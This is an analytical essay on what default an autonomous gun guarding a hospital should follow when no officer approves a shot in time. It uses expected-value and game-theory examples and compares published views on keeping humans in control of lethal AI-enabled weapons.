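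The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to reach initial operating capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). CSIS wants the new directive to cover both weapons and software that selects targets and directs other weapons.

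### When is firing better than holding fire?

Suppose the officer hasn't answered and the gun has one last chance to fire. Firing saves 10 lives if the threat is real and kills 5 people if someone has staged it. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Firing saves more lives than it costs if

*10 × p > 5 × (1 − p)*

which works out to

*p > 1/3*

On this calculation, the gun should sometimes fire even when the threat is more likely false than real. At a probability of 34 percent, firing at 100 vehicles would save 340 patients and kill 330 innocent people. Many people would reject that trade because they think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. If the hospital counts each death it causes as twice as bad as one it fails to prevent, the threshold for firing rises from one third to one half.

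A barrier also raises the threshold. Suppose a barrier stops 70 percent of bombers and harms nobody. It saves an average of 7 of the 10 patients without a shot, so firing saves only 3 more:

*3 × p > 5 × (1 − p)*

*p > 5/8*

The gun would now fire only if the software estimated at least a 62.5 percent probability that the object was a bomb. The designer can raise the threshold this way without improving the software's ability to recognize a bomb.

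### How an enemy can exploit the default

The hospital still needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose its records show that four of the last ten unanswered alarms were real. This 40 percent is above one third, so the designer sets the gun to fire when nobody answers. Over ten such alarms, the gun saves 40 patients and kills 30 innocent people.

An enemy who learns of this default stages ten more false attacks. Now only 4 of 20 alarms are real, so the gun saves 40 people and kills 80, even though its software works as before.

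The hospital then switches the default to holding fire. The enemy stops faking attacks and sends a real bomb, jamming the link so that the officer can't approve a shot. Judging by the last few months' records, the unanswered alarm is probably false, so the machine's default lets the bomb through. Whichever default the hospital chooses, the enemy can change the probability that justified it.

If the designer treats jamming as a sign that the attack is real and lets the gun fire whenever the link goes dead, the enemy will jam the link before sending the family. Keeping the default secret would help only until the enemy tests it, for example by jamming the link and driving an empty remote-controlled car at the gate.

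Game theory offers a way to choose a default without estimating *p*, by comparing the worst an enemy can do against each one. The table shows the lives lost in each case.

| | Real bomb | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gun always fires | 0 | 5 |
| Gun always holds fire | 10 | 0 |
| Gun holds fire, barrier closes | 3 on average | 0 |

Without a barrier, an enemy who knows the default can cost the hospital 5 lives if the gun always fires or 10 if it never does. The hospital could do better by making the gun unpredictable. If it fired at random in two thirds of cases, the enemy could expect to kill 3.3 people whichever attack he chose:

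*10 × 1/3 = 5 × 2/3 = 3.3*

Few people would accept a gun that uses a random number to determine whether to shoot at a van. Human rights law also allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, and it is hard to argue that a shot that depended on chance meets that standard.

With the barrier, the hospital can hold fire every time and lose no more than 3 people on average. That is better than the lottery, and the gun kills no families. Combining the barrier with a different lottery could reduce the loss to 1.9, but the gun would again fire at some families.

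These results depend on the invented figures. Holding fire does as well as always firing only if the barrier stops at least half of all bombers. The table also assumes that the gun never misses and that the enemy only wants to kill as many people as possible. An enemy who wants footage of a hospital's gun killing a family might choose the staged attack even if the bomb would kill more people.

### Three views of what the machine should do

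Amoroso and colleagues make a strong case for keeping a person in every decision. They write about systems that advise people, but their reasoning also applies to a gun that needs a person's approval to fire. They want the person to act as a fail-safe, because AI and human perception fail in different ways. For example, researchers have built images that fool AI systems but would not fool a person. High average accuracy also doesn't show whether the machine is right this time, which matters most when a single mistake would be terrible.

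They think the person must be able to judge whether the machine's conclusions are true and to reject its advice, not just sign off on it. They also point out that an officer has an incentive to accept the advice, because she will take the blame personally if she overrides the machine and is wrong, but can blame the machine if she accepts bad advice.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that commanders create some of the shortage of time. They distinguish inherent scarcity, as when a missile is already in the air, from induced scarcity, as when superiors push people to keep up with a machine. Their example of the second comes from anonymous Israeli sources, who said that AI had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. They want systems that deliberately slow down the most serious decisions, and a treaty that requires such safeguards or, failing that, national military manuals that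 do.

This is persuasive for a list of buildings to bomb, but it helps less with a van nine seconds from the gate, because nobody can slow that decision down after the alarm. The hospital would have to alter the road beforehand so that vehicles take longer to arrive, or hold fire and accept that some bombers will get through.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a default wait of five seconds before lethal decisions on people or platforms. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to intercepting incoming weapons. Five seconds would let a person who was already watching stop an obvious mistake, but it is too short for even the fastest investigation in Stanton and Baber's table. The same group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that short decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping, an objection that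 could be raised against a five-second wait.

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues for letting machines act when human review is too slow. Its best evidence comes from a tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. If an AI system can write a fix in minutes but the fix has to wait for human review, the attacker may get in first.

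The essay also says that defenders of human review should explain what the reviewer does, since the machine saves little time if she repeats all its work, and she may add nothing if she doesn't. But a call to the checkpoint avoids both problems, because it adds a fact without repeating the machine's work.

The essay recognizes that the comparison with computer security has a limit. A bad software fix can take a network down, but engineers can usually reverse it, while nobody can reverse a shot. The essay says that militaries should not rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

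War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that human delays will severely degrade the performance of AI-enabled forces, and that people will have less control over the pace. CSIS notes that most drones today need a continuous link to an operator and become useless if an enemy cuts it. If a drone on an attack mission holds fire by default when it loses its link, jamming will stop the attack every time. That gives armed forces a strong reason to build weapons that can continue without a link, whatever their policy on human approval.

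Summers seeks a middle position. He argues that Western armed forces can't keep their current form of oversight and also get the full benefit of AI's speed, so they should agree now on which judgments to reserve for people, before they finish building AI into their targeting.

Summers gives the example of an enemy commander hiding in a crowded area. A strike would be legal, but the commander is also in secret ceasefire talks, and killing him would almost certainly end them. British targeting doctrine separates the legal question of whether forces could strike from the policy question of whether they should. Summers thinks that no algorithm can settle the policy question in a case like this, so a person has to. He would also use AI to strengthen oversight, for example by having a second system look for weaknesses in each recommendation.

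This approach reserves human attention for the cases where it is likely to matter most, but someone or something has to recognize those cases. If the hospital reserved every case involving passengers for the officer, the software would first have to detect the passengers. An enemy could hide them by sending the family in a van with covered windows. Summers himself warns that software can shape a commander's choices by selecting which options the commander sees.

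### The facts they disagree about

The three positions differ partly in values, but several of their disagreements are about facts that armed forces could investigate.

One open question is whether reviewers catch errors that the machine misses. Amoroso and colleagues expect them to, given suitable conditions. The Cipher Brief essay agrees that they sometimes do, but says that such errors are becoming rarer. Both could be right, depending on how fast decisions must be made. Testers could plant false requests to find the speed at which review stops being useful, but they would have to repeat the tests because the answer will change as the software improves.

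They also disagree about how much of the time pressure is real. Investigators could sample past decisions and ask what the military would have lost by waiting another hour. Waiting to strike a fixed building may often lose nothing, but an incoming rocket would have landed by then. Summers's example falls in between, because the commander is about to leave for an unknown location. If most urgent decisions turned out to be like the one about the building, the case for slowing down would be much stronger.

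Summers's plan depends on whether people can describe the reserved judgments clearly enough for a machine to recognize them. Testers could give the system cases that call for those judgments but are disguised as routine, and count how many it passes to a person. A system that did well on ordinary cases but missed the disguised ones would let an enemy keep cases from human review by disguising them.

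None of these tests would settle how many patients' lives justify the risk of killing a family. The hospital's authorities have to make that value judgment before the alarm, because it determines what the machine does by default when nobody has time to think.

Based on the figures above, the default for the gun at the gate should depend on the target. If a small drone with nobody aboard flies at the wards, the gun can fire automatically within strict limits, because a mistake would usually destroy only a machine, though falling bullets or debris could hurt someone. If a van approaches and nobody answers, the gun should hold fire while the barrier closes, provided the barrier stops most bombers. The hospital should build both rules into the equipment, because an order to hold fire was not enough on the morning Flight PS752 was shot down.
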